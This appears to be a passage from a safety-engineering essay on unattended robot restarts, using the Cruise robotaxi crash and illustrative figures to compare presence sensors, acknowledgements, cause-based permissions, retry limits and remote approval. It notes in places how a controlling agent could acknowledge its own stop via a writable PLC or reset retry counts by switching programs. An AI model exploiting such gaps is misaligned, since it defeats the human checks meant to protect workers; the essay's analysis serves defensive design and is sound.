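Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. As a result, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

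The software used the car's latest tracking data on nearby objects to work out where the impact had been. By then the car had largely lost track of the pedestrian. Its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The collision check therefore had the same gap in its data as the tracking system.

A camera on the left side did show her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped, but the software did not identify them as a person. The car stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis of the same reports by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

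A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map showed the edge of the lane incorrectly. With a correct map, the car might not have moved, despite the mistake about the impact.

Remote staff couldn't prevent the second movement because the car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in the road may have led to the opposite choice. Plant operators who want their robots back in production within seconds are under similar pressure, but they have less justification for restarting so quickly, since a stopped arm doesn't block a street.

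Waiting alone might not have been enough. According to interview notes in the company's report, one remote operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard the bumps, yet Cruise first classed the accident as minor based on the remote team's description. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best light, which makes the admissions about the software more credible than the excuses.

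Cruise's recall of the software in November 2023 covered 950 units. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise explains that the car's response to a crash depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to NHTSA's investigation file, Cruise said the defect was that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". NHTSA warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury.

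### What each check costs and misses

The table shows five checks, each applied separately to the illustrative cell, which stops every 4 hours on average over a 12-hour night. Without restarts, the cell runs for 3.8 hours on average. The figures are calculated as if automatic restarts were instant and as if, whenever a check blocked a restart, the cell stayed stopped until morning.

| Check | Running hours per night | What it can miss |
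|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated presence detection, with a false alarm at 1 stop in 20 | 11.1 | People the sensor can't detect; worn or loose parts |
| A hard-wired button at the cell, with no one on site | 3.8 | People and faults that whoever presses it overlooks |
| Permissions by cause, with 1 stop in 4 reserved for a person on site | 8.4 | A dangerous stop with a harmless status message |
| A limit of one automatic restart per night | 7.0 | Whatever caused the first stop |
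| Approval by a remote person, at 10 minutes per stop | 11.5 | Anything outside the camera's view or that a hurried person overlooks |

Presence detection keeps the cell running for most of the night and works even if the agent is wrong about why the arm stopped. The integrator wires the sensor into the arm's safety inputs, so the arm can't move while the sensor detects somebody, whatever commands arrive over the network. But a motion sensor can meet its safety rating and still miss someone who is unconscious or pinned under the gripper.

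A laser scanner can detect a person who isn't moving, although neither sensor would detect a loose bolt. The scanner also reacts to a dropped part or a trolley in its field. If such objects cause it to block one restart in five, the cell runs for about 9.0 hours instead of 11.1. A plant can recover some of that time by adjusting the scanner to ignore small objects, but the scanner may then also miss an arm or a leg.

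A hard-wired acknowledgement requires somebody to press a button or turn a key at the cell. Universal Robots' PROFIsafe acknowledgement can serve the same purpose, unless the signal comes from a PLC that the agent can write to, since the agent could then acknowledge the stop itself. Requiring a person to acknowledge every stop ends unattended recovery. For a torn suction cup or a jammed part, the requirement loses no running time, since somebody has to come in anyway.

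That is a reason to set restart permissions by the cause of the stop. A controller might allow an automatic restart after a joint came close to a speed limit, refer a stop at the force limit to a remote person, and require someone on site after a safety fault or if a door has opened. Any stop it can't identify should also require someone on site. Vague messages such as ABB's "guard stop" could put a large share of stops in that group, and better status data would then add enough running hours to justify its cost. Even precise messages can mislead, as the force-limit stops did in the hypothetical night with the loose gripper.

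A retry limit would have helped there. Its cost depends on how many stops a night has. If the cell stops at an average rate of λ per running hour, the kth permitted restart adds this many running hours on average:

(1/λ) × the probability that an uninterrupted night would contain more than k stops

For the cell that stops every 4 hours, the first restart adds 3.2 hours of running time, the second 2.3 and the third 1.4. The cell that stops once in 24 hours runs for 11.6 of the 12 hours with one restart. A reliable cell therefore loses very little running time if the controller calls a person at the second stop. An unreliable cell loses more, but it is also the one that most needs somebody to look at it.

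In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting retries for each type of failure instead of limiting the total. A robot's controller could count stops by place and cause, and it should keep the same count when the agent loads a different program. In the hypothetical night, the agent changed programs twice, and a separate count for each program would have started from zero each time.

With approval by a remote person, this cell loses only half an hour a night, plus the cost of wages, and the camera view the person needs may be a legal requirement anyway. But if the agent presents a diagnosis, a supporting picture and an "approve" button, the person is mostly checking the agent's reasoning. They are more likely to notice something the agent missed if they see live video of the whole cell before reading the diagnosis.

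### How many dangerous restarts to expect

Suppose a robot restarts N times a year, someone is within its reach at a fraction p of those restarts, and the check fails to detect them a fraction m of the time. The expected number of dangerous restarts a year is

N × p × m

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 300 restarts a year and a check misses 10% of people. Someone might be in reach at 1 restart in 1,000 in a sealed cell, and at 1 in 100 on an open warehouse floor. The check would then miss a person about once every 33 years in the cell and once every 3 years on the floor. A second check that also misses 10% would cut those rates to a tenth, but only if its misses are unrelated to those of the first.

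| | Sealed cell | Open warehouse floor |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.03 a year, or one in 33 years | 0.3 a year, or one in about 3 years |
| Two independent checks | 0.003 a year, or one in 333 years | 0.03 a year, or one in 33 years |
| Two checks with the same blind spot | 0.03 a year | 0.3 a year |

A dangerous restart here means the robot moves while someone is within reach. Many such restarts would injure nobody. On these assumptions, the warehouse robot needs two independent checks to match the sealed cell's rate of dangerous restarts with one. An operator with 100 warehouse robots would still expect three dangerous restarts a year with both checks, and 30 if the second check added nothing.

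Real pairs of checks fall somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent. If the second check misses half of the people the first one missed, it only halves the number of dangerous restarts. Two cameras in a lights-out building can both fail because it is dark. A remote technician and an AI agent looking at the same video will both miss anyone outside the frame. At Cruise, the collision check added little because it relied on tracking data that had already lost the pedestrian, while the wheel sensors worked on a different principle.

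In a sealed cell, a door switch and a radar inside make a fairly good pair. If somebody has bridged the switch, the radar still works, and if the radar misses a technician keeping still behind the milling machine, the controller has a record that the door opened. Both fail if the technician enters through a bridged door and then keeps still. This is more likely than it sounds, because people often bridge a door switch to work on a stopped robot, and someone bent over a gripper may hardly move.

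The open floor has no door whose opening can be recorded. A carrier's scanner covers the ground in front of it, and a ceiling camera gives a remote person another angle. A picker kneeling beside a tall shelf could be hidden from both. More cameras on the same ceiling would help less than a different type of sensor, or a rule that the carrier starts slowly enough for people to get out of the way.

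The 10% is also an assumption, and an integrator can test it. With the power locked off, someone can stand, crouch and lie still everywhere a person fits, including under the gripper, while a colleague records whether each sensor detects them. The positions where both sensors fail matter more than either sensor's average detection rate.

The risk also varies between stops, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 10 of the sealed cell's 300 stops a year follow unexpected contact, and that someone is in reach at 1 in 10 of those. With a single check, these 10 stops produce 0.1 dangerous restarts a year, and the other 290 produce about 0.03. If the plant sends a person to the cell for those 10 and automates the rest, it waits for somebody ten times a year and removes more than three quarters of the dangerous automatic restarts. The benefit is probably larger, because a person in reach after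 a contact stop may be pinned and unable to move, and a motion sensor could miss far more than 10% of people in that position.
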